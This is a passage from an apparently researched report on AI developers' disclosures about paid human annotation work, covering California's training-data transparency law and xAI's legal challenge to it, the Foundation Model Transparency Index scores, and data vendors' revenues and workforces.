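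Inflection AI, a smaller company that develops language models with an emphasis on emotional intelligence, went through the twelve items one by one in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). The company reports training on datasets it commissioned, as well as on public, licensed and synthetic data. It is one of the few companies to describe its labels, which record qualities of the data, such as whether it is friendly, positive, repetitive or negative.

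"Commissioned" suggests that Inflection paid others to produce data to its specifications, most likely with some human work. The company does not say who applied the labels, or whether they were applied to model outputs or other text, so they may not have been human feedback. It gives the total size as 4 to 5 petabytes and says it uses between thousands and hundreds of thousands of examples per dataset, but doesn't break this down by source.

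Shen and colleagues found that Google's brief statement covers all of its generative AI services, from advertising and phones to search, YouTube and Gemini. Google admits more directly than OpenAI that some of its datasets include personal information. xAI's filing lists broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. Johnston considers Anthropic's filing the most detailed of the large companies', despite its faults, as do Shen and colleagues.

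### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, posted its filing while trying to have the law stopped. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and forces it to speak, in violation of the First. It also considers the law too vague.

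The case is about how much a state can make a developer disclose, so the outcome could affect any future law about annotators. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) called the statute "modest on its face" but thought the lawsuit worth following for its constitutional arguments.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The state's Department of Justice called the ruling a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the judge rejected a request for emergency relief and did not decide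 that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that the summaries give consumers factual information about a product, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California, although the institute, based at Columbia University, exists to defend free speech. It argues that the public needs accurate information about AI systems and that the law does not seem to burden xAI's own speech unduly.

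The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still have to file. If xAI wins this appeal, California can't enforce the law against the company for the time being, but the main constitutional questions will go back to the lower court.

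### The case for keeping summaries general

The California filings are vague partly because lawmakers loosened the bill's requirements. The bill originally called for "a description" of the datasets. After opponents objected that it was technically hard to follow, used unclear terms and did too little to protect trade secrets, lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give sizes as ranges. Opponents also argued that only high-risk systems should have to meet such standards. A company that files a short, general statement can fairly say it is doing what the final text requires.

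The strongest argument for keeping disclosures general is that details would help competitors. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI told the court that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too, and vice versa. This argument is more convincing for human data than for web pages, which anyone can crawl. A vendor that has recruited tax lawyers for one developer can offer the same lawyers to its rivals, who would know what to order if the developer disclosed the vendor and the subject.

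The argument is weaker against the summaries companies have had to publish. OpenAI and Inflection name no commercial dataset in their California filings, and a rival would learn nothing useful from knowing that OpenAI has human trainers.

xAI also questions what consumers gain from the law. Its critics and its opponents partly agree here. Shen and colleagues, who want better disclosure, call the problem a "specification gap": legislators promise to protect people but require information that is too general for the purpose. They also describe an "enforcement gap" and an "impact gap", meaning that nobody checks the disclosures and that companies may not change their behaviour even when the disclosures are accurate. More detail wouldn't help most consumers, who rarely read long disclosures. It would help journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who could explain it to everyone else.

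Their comparison with American food labels illustrates the enforcement problem. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped this kind of sampling. Inspectors can test food in a laboratory, but nobody can find out from a finished model how much its annotators earned or which vendor hired them. A regulator would need access to records, or complaints from workers and vendors who knew a statement was false.

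Food labels also show how companies can comply without informing anybody. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since makers faced little risk from reporting too much. Developers can similarly state that their data may include nearly every kind of material, and no one can prove them wrong. Anthropic did something like this for consumer data, writing that its training sets may include such data to the extent that it is present in their sources.

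Detailed filings carry a further risk for developers, because an honest account of training data can help a copyright owner or privacy regulator build a case against them. The penalties in such a case may be much greater than 2,500 dollars. Shen and colleagues conclude that a company may rationally choose to break the disclosure law and accept the smaller penalty. The risk is less serious for annotators' work, which the developer has normally paid for and has a contract to use.

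AI disclosure laws specify almost nothing about labour. Shen and colleagues list the information that different policy goals would require, but they could not cite any existing AI law that requires disclosure of vendors, contracts or data workers' pay. The California Labor Federation supported AB 2013, but mainly for the sake of workers whom employers might hire or evaluate using AI, rather than those who produce the training data. It wanted the workers being assessed to know about that data. Shen and colleagues want future laws to cover data workers explicitly, and they cite California's 2010 law on slavery and trafficking in supply chains as a precedent.

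### Human data is easier to find than human feedback

The filings show, with varying certainty, that companies used human data directly. The table lists what each company has said about people's work and whether that work counts as human feedback in the narrow sense of judging a model's outputs.

| Developer and law | Human work mentioned | Human feedback in the narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU | Data created by OpenAI, vendors and professionals, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Not mentioned |
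| OpenAI, California | Information from users, human trainers and researchers, for its systems in general | Could be included |
| Anthropic, California | Data labelling services, for Claude models in general | "Human preference data" |
| Inflection AI, California | Commissioned datasets, for its models in general | Could be included, if people applied the labels to model outputs |

OpenAI's European summaries are the best evidence for particular models, because the company had to answer a question about each one and a false answer could lead to a large fine. They confirm that OpenAI, one of the leading closed developers, was still paying for human work in 2026. The California filings cover whole product lines, so a developer that used preference labels for a model in 2022 and then stopped could still truthfully mention them.

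Few companies mention preference labels, but this is only weak evidence that few use them. The European form has no question that would bring them up, and OpenAI left label types out of its California filing, even though state law requires them.

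## A count of disclosures across developers

Legal filings are hard to compare because each company decides how much to write. The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes comparison easier. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have used it to grade many developers against a single list of questions. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the index has covered makers of image and video models as well as language models. It is the nearest thing to a survey of developers' paid human work, but it measures how open companies are, so a company can get full marks for stating that it used no such work.

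### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies, each on one main model. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which its disclosures meet a written standard. Two members of the team scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

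Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the scores were zeros. The companies averaged about 31 points out of 100 before they had a chance to respond. Two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree 57 percent of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The real scorers' agreement was about three quarters of the way from 57 percent to 100 percent, which is good. Two scorers usually judged a company's answer the same way, but nobody checked whether the answers were true.

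Seven companies wrote their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers used public documents to write the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. All 13 companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as the others. The companies could include facts they had never published, and those willing to write a report were probably already more open. The researchers seem to have missed little public information about training. They had an AI agent search the same sources, and for each company it found extra material on at most one of the indicators about data, computing power and other training resources.

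### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the latest result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Transparency probably did decline, but the 17-point drop exaggerates how much, because the researchers changed the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. The researchers also made several indicators stricter because they found that companies were getting points for useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text.

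The set of companies scored also changed between 2024 and 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers, all of which had written their own reports. Nine companies were scored in both years. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing the instructions it gives to people who create data, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, although its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 had described its annotators' work in detail. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The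 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). NVIDIA, Microsoft, Apple and Cohere were among the companies that declined.

### Three points for human work

Twelve of the 2025 indicators are about how a company acquired its training data, and three of those are about paid human work:

- **Sources.** The company lists its five largest sources of new human-generated data, such as an in-house team or a named vendor. "New" means that the company acquired the data specifically to build the model.
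- **Instructions.** The company discloses what it told each source to produce. If a vendor manages the workers, the instructions to the vendor are enough.
- **Pay, location and protections.** The company gives the workers' pay, names any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and describes protections such as safeguards for people who handle violent material.

The scoring rules for these indicators give credit for candour even when it reveals little. A company can earn the third point by saying that it does not know how the workers are treated. A company that reports using no new human-generated data gets all three points, since it has no sources, instructions or workers to describe.

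On average, the companies earned 31 percent of the 12 data acquisition points. IBM got all 12, AI21 Labs got 11, and Writer got 7. Google and Meta got 4 each, Anthropic got 3, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek got 2 each. OpenAI got 1, for describing its web crawler. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI got none.

### Full marks for opposite answers

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published the answers on which the scores are based. The reports on four language model developers show that the points provide little information about use.

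| Developer and model | Points for human work | What the report contains | Direct use of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 3 of 3 | In-house annotators rate, correct and compare answers | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 of 3 | In-house teams, outside vendors and crowd workers | Yes |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 3 of 3 | No new human-generated data | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 of 3 | "Human trainers" among the sources of data | Yes |

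AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gave the fullest account of human feedback. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, its annotators look for bias, harmful content, factual errors and inconsistency in the model's answers. They rewrite poor answers for use in later training and compare new versions of the model with old ones. The company also has people choose between answers from an early version of Jamba 1.6 and uses their choices for RLHF. Members of the data team work in Israel and earn between $60,000 and $150,000, depending on their role.

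The report is less consistent than its score suggests. AI21 Labs left human work out of its list of methods for acquiring data, but the scorers still gave it the point. Anyone who read only that answer would conclude that the company had no annotators. The company's sentence on RLHF follows the researchers' sample answer almost word for word, with the names of its own models filled in, but it is probably accurate, because AI21 Labs had described RLHF in its own words a year earlier.

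Anthropic got no points for human work, but there is good evidence that it used human workers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the material used to train those two models. That card is more explicit than the 2026 card for Opus 5. It also had the passage on crowd workers that Anthropic was still using in July 2026.

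Anthropic lost the point for sources because it mentioned in-house teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors" without naming the vendors. The scorers wrote that it had provided no information, which is fair given that they wanted a list, but the answer does show that Anthropic acquired human-generated data. Anthropic had published instructions to annotators in its early RLHF research, but the scorers gave no credit for these because they could not tell whether it still used them. On the third indicator, they found substantial information about protections for crowd workers but nothing about pay.

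OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to all three, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. For its methods of acquiring data, it copied the standard sentence from its system cards, which mentions users, human trainers and researchers. The scorers considered this sentence too vague for a point, but it is barely enough to code OpenAI as a user of human data.

### What IBM denied

IBM answered, "We did not acquire net new human-generated data." This is the only denial in the four reports, and it is limited to data acquired specifically to build the model. Under the researchers' definitions, an existing set of human preference labels is a public or licensed dataset, so a company can train on one and still report no new human data.

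IBM licensed existing data from four suppliers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists one of them as Scale, presumably Scale AI, the vendor that supplied some of the contractors for InstructGPT. IBM does not describe what it licensed, but it may have been annotators' work, since Scale AI is known for selling that. The term "net new" also does not rule out the reuse of labels that IBM had collected for earlier Granite models, which would count as direct use.

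IBM said it had used other models to generate its data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its denial is plausible. Still, the denial does not show that Granite 3.3 was trained without human feedback.

Readers who search the reports for other denials could mistake sample text for a company's own statement. Below each company's answer, the researchers print a sample of a good answer, and the sample for data acquisition includes the sentence "Humans do not create new data". That sentence appears even in the report on Anthropic, where it is false as a description of the company.

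### The unnamed denials of 2024

Wan and colleagues recall that in the 2024 edition "multiple companies clarified they do not use human labor" to create training data. They do not name the companies or quote the denials, so it is unclear how many companies denied using human labor and whether the denials concerned chat assistants. The 14 developers in that edition included Stability AI, scored on a video model, and the group behind the code-writing model StarCoder. A denial from either would be weak evidence about how companies train assistants.

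The 2024 indicators defined human labour as the work of people who collect, annotate, clean or validate data, whether for the developer directly or on its behalf. This is much broader than preference labelling, and a company could truthfully deny using any such labour only if nobody had checked its data by hand. Such a denial would also have been broader than IBM's in 2025, which covered only newly acquired data.

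Denials could also raise a company's score in 2024, since developers that used no data workers got the point for labour protections. Wan and colleagues list human labour among the three areas with the most new disclosure that year, so some of the rise from 37 to 58 came from companies reporting that they had no such labour to describe.

Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) gives reason to be cautious about brief denials. In it, the company describes hiring an outside vendor to test its Jurassic-2 model on up to 15,000 prompts, with three people judging each answer, which could mean as many as 45,000 judgments. The evaluators also rewrote poor answers for later training. Yet when asked which third parties had helped to develop the model, AI21 Labs answered that none had. That answer would look like a clear denial if it were the only evidence, and the company received the point for it.

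A year later, AI21 Labs reported that its human-generated data came only from its own staff, but it described their instructions in much the same words it had used for the vendor's evaluators. The company may have brought the work in-house and kept the instructions, or reused its earlier answer.

### From four reports to a range

The 2025 index covers 12 developers, excluding Midjourney, which makes images. According to the four reports in the table, three developers used human data directly and one did not. The other eight (Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, Writer and xAI) are not coded here, but their reports may contain this information.

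Leaving the eight out would give 75 percent, but this would assume that they resemble the other four. It is safer to work out the lowest and highest shares that fit the evidence:

lowest share = number coded yes / all developers

highest share = (all developers − number coded no) / all developers

If none of the eight used human data, the share is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. If all of them did, it is 11 out of 12, or 92 percent. The same method works for developers whose reports really don't mention human data, since they may or may not have hired annotators.

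The range depends on a few judgments about coding:

| How the developers are coded | Yes | No | Unsettled | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the four reports above | 3 | 1 | 8 | 25–92% |
| OpenAI's sentence is too vague to count | 2 | 1 | 9 | 17–92% |
| IBM's denial is too narrow to count | 3 | 0 | 9 | 25–100% |
| Technical reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also count | 5 | 1 | 6 | 42–92% |

The last row goes beyond the index, but the evidence for it is strong. The researchers scored DeepSeek on R1 and Alibaba on Qwen3, and both developers' technical reports describe annotators checking answers during training.

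A denial like IBM's was worth three points, so the published scores also limit how many of the eight could have made one. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI each got two points or fewer for data acquisition as a whole. Meta got four, but it lost credit for instructions, which a full denial would have earned. If the scorers applied their rules consistently, only Google and Writer could have made such a denial. Coding all 12 reports would therefore leave the top of the range between 75 and 92 percent.

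There is some reason to think the true share is in the upper part of the range. A company that used no new human data could have earned three points by saying so in one sentence. Amazon and Meta wrote their own reports and did not get those points. OpenAI did not claim them either, and it does use human trainers. The inference is weaker for Mistral and xAI, which did not write their own reports. Any company may also refuse on principle to discuss its data. Google, for one, told the researchers that details about training data could help someone poison it.

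The 12 developers are not a random sample, so these ranges are not margins of error like those pollsters report. The researchers chose prominent companies, and several important ones refused to take part. Each developer also counts equally, so IBM's Granite has the same weight as OpenAI's o3, regardless of how widely each is used.

The count would be lower if it included only human feedback in the narrow sense, in which people choose between answers. Of the four reports, only the one on AI21 Labs explicitly links such choices to the training of a named model.

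The count also covers models that were current in May 2025, when the companies chose which ones to submit. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, although the paper by Wan and colleagues was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* with a 2026 date.

Wan and colleagues expect companies to be more open about training data in the next edition, because the European Union requires summaries of it. They designed the new indicators to match the categories in the European form. But that form has no field for paid human work, so a company could complete it properly and still get none of the three points for sources, instructions and working conditions.

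## Contracts, revenue and spending on human data

Data vendors are more willing to discuss their growth than developers are to discuss their annotators, especially when the vendors are raising money. Vendors' revenue is evidence of demand for human data, and press reports and the vendors' own statements often name the buyers. Most of the figures come from people who profit if demand looks strong, so they are worth checking against one another.

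### Surge AI and Scale AI

Edwin Chen, a data scientist who had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter, founded Surge AI in 2020 with his savings. Surge sells preference labels, demonstrations, rubrics, safety tests and simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. Surge has not published a more recent figure.

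Contrary's profile of Surge lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral as customers. According to the profile, Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. The list includes at least one former customer, OpenAI, which left in 2025. OpenAI kept its contracts with two other vendors, Mercor and Invisible Technologies, so it probably changed suppliers rather than stopped buying data. Cohere, an early customer, had left in 2023 to do its annotation in-house.

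Surge has more than 1 million gig workers, according to the same profile. Vendors' headcounts mostly measure how many people have signed up, and few of Surge's workers can be doing much work. Even if Surge had paid them all of its 2024 revenue, they would have earned an average of $1,200 each that year.

Scale AI started in 2016, labelling images for self-driving cars, and later supplied many of the human ratings used to train chatbots. Its revenue in 2024 was about $870 million. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Kang quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025. In *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge, Dzieza and Field (2025) describe a workforce of hundreds of thousands of people worldwide.

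### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new AI laboratory. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta's payment was 16 times Scale's revenue for the previous year, but it doesn't count as spending on human data because Meta was paying for part of the company and for Wang.

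Other developers now had to send their orders to a firm that a competitor half owned. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave because of worries that its strategy and technical methods might leak. Contrary's profile lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI as having ended their contracts.

Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, contradicted this in September 2025, saying that the company was still working with all four. He had an obvious reason to play down the losses, but both accounts could be roughly right. Dzieza and Field found that major customers had come back "at least in some capacity", and a developer can move most of its budget elsewhere while keeping one small project running.

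Scale also told The Verge that its data business and its applications business were each making "nine figures" of revenue. Their combined revenue would therefore be less than $2 billion, so the company may have missed the forecast that Bloomberg reported.

The customers who left Scale kept buying human data. Handshake, a rival vendor, told Dzieza and Field that demand for its experts tripled overnight, and Turing also reported a jump. Vendors exaggerate, but Handshake's later revenue makes its claim credible. The large developers could have used the loss of a main supplier to test whether they could do without human data, but they seem to have looked for another supplier instead.

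### Mercor's accounts

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting agency that matched American startups with programmers abroad. It now supplies lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to AI developers. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The investors include NVIDIA, which develops the Nemotron models.

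Mercor's sales are better evidence of spending on human data than valuations, which depend on what investors hope for. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported on one of the company's financial documents. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (茄子, 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models.

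By its own accounts, Mercor alone took in roughly $559 million from model developers in six months, which is strong evidence that they still buy human data on a large scale. Mercor wants to impress investors, but it would risk lawsuits if it showed them false accounts.

Press reports more often quote a larger figure, annualized revenue of $2 billion, which is June's revenue multiplied by 12. June's revenue was therefore about $167 million. The other five months averaged $89 million, an annual rate of about $1.1 billion. Many vendors' figures are run rates of this kind, which one busy month can inflate.

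The Chinese summary also gives Mercor's revenue growth as 70 percent from the same period of 2025, which can't be right. That would require revenue of $361 million in the first half of 2025, but Mercor's annualized revenue was $75 million that February and $500 million in September. The comparison may be with the second half of 2025.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year. This roughly fits the larger revenue figure of $2 billion, because Mercor passes on around two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be $1.33 billion. Both figures came from Mercor, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent.

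The figure of 30,000 is a much better estimate of how many people are working than Foody's claim that Mercor has "more than five million experts in our network getting paid". Divided among five million people, $4 million a day would be 80 cents each.

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was also a customer, despite owning 49 percent of Scale, until a security breach at Mercor in March 2026. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Meta left because of the breach and had not returned by late July.

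Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, because it expects to sell more to startups and large companies that want to test or adapt models for their own use. If that happens, Mercor's total revenue will become weaker evidence about how the leading models are trained.

### Handshake, Turing and Invisible

Several other vendors started as recruiting or staffing companies. Handshake ran a job site for college students before it entered the market in 2025. Its annualized revenue from AI training passed $150 million that November and reached $550 million in January 2026. It has since risen to nearly $1 billion, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, which cites two people familiar with the company's finances. This gross figure includes what Handshake pays its contractors.

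Turing placed software engineers with companies until 2022, when OpenAI hired it to help train Codex, a model for writing code. Invisible Technologies, once a service for delegating office chores to workers overseas, now manages annotation projects from recruitment to delivery. Invisible's 2024 revenue was $134 million, according to Contrary Research's profile of Mercor.

| Vendor | Revenue | People | Reported customers | Main source |
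|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | Over 1 million gig workers (August 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral; OpenAI until 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Scale AI | About $870 million in 2024 | Hundreds of thousands | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Scale in September 2025 | Dzieza and Field |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | 30,000 paid contractors (August 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind; Meta until 2026 | 茄子 |
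| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year, gross (2026) | A network of 18 million students and alumni, most of them not annotators | Unnamed AI developers | The Information |
| Turing | About $300 million a year | A pool of over 3 million developers (2026) | OpenAI, from 2022 | Contrary Research |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million in 2024 | No figure | OpenAI (2025) | Contrary Research |

### From general labelling to expert work

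The Australian company Appen was once a giant of general data labelling, and five technology companies provided 80 percent of its revenue. Its market value fell from over $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025. Spending on human data grew quickly for much of that time, but developers had begun to want other kinds of work from suppliers other than Appen.

Developers now order rubrics, difficult tasks and simulated workplaces from people with professional expertise. Vendors told Dzieza and Field that software engineering was most in demand, followed by finance and consulting. These fields are valuable, and answers in them are fairly easy to check. One vendor had also received a request for woodworking.

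A simulated workplace, which the industry calls a reinforcement learning environment, is a working copy of the software and files an employee would use. A model can practise in it without emailing real customers or changing a real payroll. By August 2026 Surge was marketing these environments as its biggest product. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Foody had personally backed Deeptune, according to Dina.

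Chen has said that developers are also still buying the older kinds of data. Chen sells both the older and newer kinds and so has a commercial interest in the claim, but NVIDIA's mention of newly collected preference data in October 2026 is consistent with it.

In a Mercor project, the client decides what kind of work it wants its model to learn, and Mercor advertises for people who do that work. An AI system interviews applicants by video for about 20 minutes. Those who pass go through identity and background checks and sign agreements to keep the project confidential and give up their rights to what they write.

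The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows a worker it calls Katya through an AI training project. She wrote requests to a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then criteria for grading other answers. Hundreds of people worked on the project, and each task took several hours. Reviewers usually check the results. A screenwriter who worked on similar projects waited to discuss a task with a reviewer in a video call that ran around the clock, according to an account in Longreads.

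The client receives the requests, answers and criteria, and can train a model on them or keep them as a private test. Katya did not know who the client was or what it wanted the work for.

Mercor bills clients by the hour. It paid experts an average of $85 an hour in October 2025. Adding a mark-up of about 35 percent, an older figure from Contrary's profile, would bring the client's price to about $115 an hour. A rubric can take ten hours or more, and people in the industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 10,000 rubrics would cost $11.5 million and 100,000 would cost $115 million. A few large orders could therefore add up to several hundred million dollars a year.

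### The billion-dollar estimate

Articles about this market often repeat the claim that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data. An AI Superior article on labelling prices gives this figure for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and attributes it to unnamed "industry analysis".

The claim that every leading Western developer is spending over a billion appears in the description of *The Data Factory*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. This is the closest thing to a named origin, though the claim may be older. The guest was Manu Sharma, chief executive of Labelbox, which sells to such developers. Sharma is well placed to hear about customers' budgets, but a vendor also benefits if developers believe their rivals are spending heavily.

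ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and simulated environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year, according to Contrary's profile of Surge. Both companies' figures are for planned spending, and part of the cost of an environment is ordinary software development.

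Estimates for the whole market imply spending in the same range. Investors and industry insiders told Dzieza and Field that spending would exceed $10 billion in 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. That would average nearly $2 billion each. DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts the total across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' internal work. The average would be somewhat under $1.4 billion for the same five buyers. Dzieza and Field warn that no good statistics exist, so these are informed guesses.

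Such guesses change as people repeat them. The summary of Dzieza and Field's article in *the invisible labor of ai*, an entry for the Online Journalism Awards, makes it sound as if Mercor's services alone cost $10 billion, which is about five times the company's highest reported run rate.

Mercor's accounts provide a partial check. If five developers supplied nearly all of the $559 million, each paid Mercor an average of about $110 million in six months, a rate of $220 million a year. Large developers use several vendors, so the biggest buyers could plausibly spend close to $1 billion each in 2026. Nobody has published evidence that every leading developer spends that much, and an average could include one company spending $3 billion and another spending very little.

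Much higher estimates are less convincing. Contrary's profile of Surge estimates the market at $35 billion to $70 billion. It starts with nearly $700 billion of capital spending at five technology giants, attributes half of it to computing, and assumes that companies spend 10 to 20 percent as much on data as on computing. The last assumption comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data, a conflict of interest that Contrary acknowledges.

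The assumption looks too high for Anthropic. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At 10 to 20 percent of that spending, annualized, its data would cost $4 billion to $8 billion a year. That is at least half of DePue's estimate for the entire market, and possibly more than all of it.

Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argues that human data probably costs more than the computing used to train a leading model. Anthropic's total computing bill is far larger than any estimate of its spending on annotators. A budget of $1 billion a year for human data would be about 2.5 percent of what the company was spending on computing and infrastructure. Kang's claim could still be true, because the computing bill also covers experiments and serving customers.

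Securities filings are stronger sources than podcasts and press leaks because investors can sue a company over a material misstatement. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to go public, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. But American accounting rules do not require companies to report spending on annotators or data vendors separately, so a company can include it in research costs without disclosing how much it pays for human data.

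### Chinese developers as customers

The six leading Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to Contrary's profile of Surge. The profile lists Surge among the suppliers and reports that Chen has travelled to China to meet executives. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for Chinese model developers as customers, according to two people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

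If the estimate is roughly right, some Chinese developers use far more paid human work than one would guess from their technical reports. Contrary does not name the six, so the money can't be attributed to DeepSeek or Alibaba. The estimate also leaves out whatever Chinese developers spend on annotators in China.

### Tracing a payment to a model

Meta's $150 million order from Surge shows how hard it is to connect spending with a particular model. Meta paid in 2024 and released Llama 4 in April 2025, which is consistent with Surge's annotators having helped to train it, but Contrary's profile describes Llama 4 as relying heavily on data that AI had made and labelled, without needing Surge's workforce. The order may have gone into an earlier Llama, a model for another product, a set of tests, or something Meta never released.

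Vendors sell the same kinds of material for training and for testing. In January 2026 Mercor published APEX-Agents, a test of whether AI agents can do the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Mercor surveyed hundreds of professionals, built simulated projects, and had experts write the tasks and grading criteria. The leading models completed less than a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt, and the best agents completed 40 percent when given up to eight attempts. A developer could have bought the same tasks privately and trained on them.

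Tests also help vendors sell training data. Scale's head of research told Dzieza and Field that customers would ideally use its evaluations to find a model's weaknesses, then buy data from Scale to correct them. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited Surge's tests when they released new models in 2026. These citations confirm that experts' work affects how developers measure their models, but not that either company trained those models on Surge's data.

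Adding up vendors' revenue can also count the same money twice when one vendor finds workers through another. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers. Suppose a developer paid Scale $100 for their work, Scale passed $70 to Mercor, and Mercor paid the engineers $50. The two vendors would report $170 of revenue, although the developer had spent only $100. Handshake's founder has said that established vendors came to the company for experts before it sold data itself. Nobody has published figures on how common these arrangements are.

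Vendor revenue understates spending on human data when developers employ their own annotators, because they pay them through payroll. When Cohere stopped using Surge, Surge's revenue no longer included Cohere's payments, but people at Cohere continued annotating.

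## Testimony, leaks and lawsuits from the workforce

Vendors' accounts show that developers spend heavily on human data, but only the workers can describe the data they produce. Most don't know which developer it is for, and those who find out usually have to keep it secret.

### Katya's projects

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for his Verge article about an annotator called Katya. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Katya had gone into content marketing but found that AI had automated much of the work. She found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. She went through the usual AI interview and background check, and also had to install monitoring software on her computer.

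Her first project was to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for a customer known only as "the client". Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

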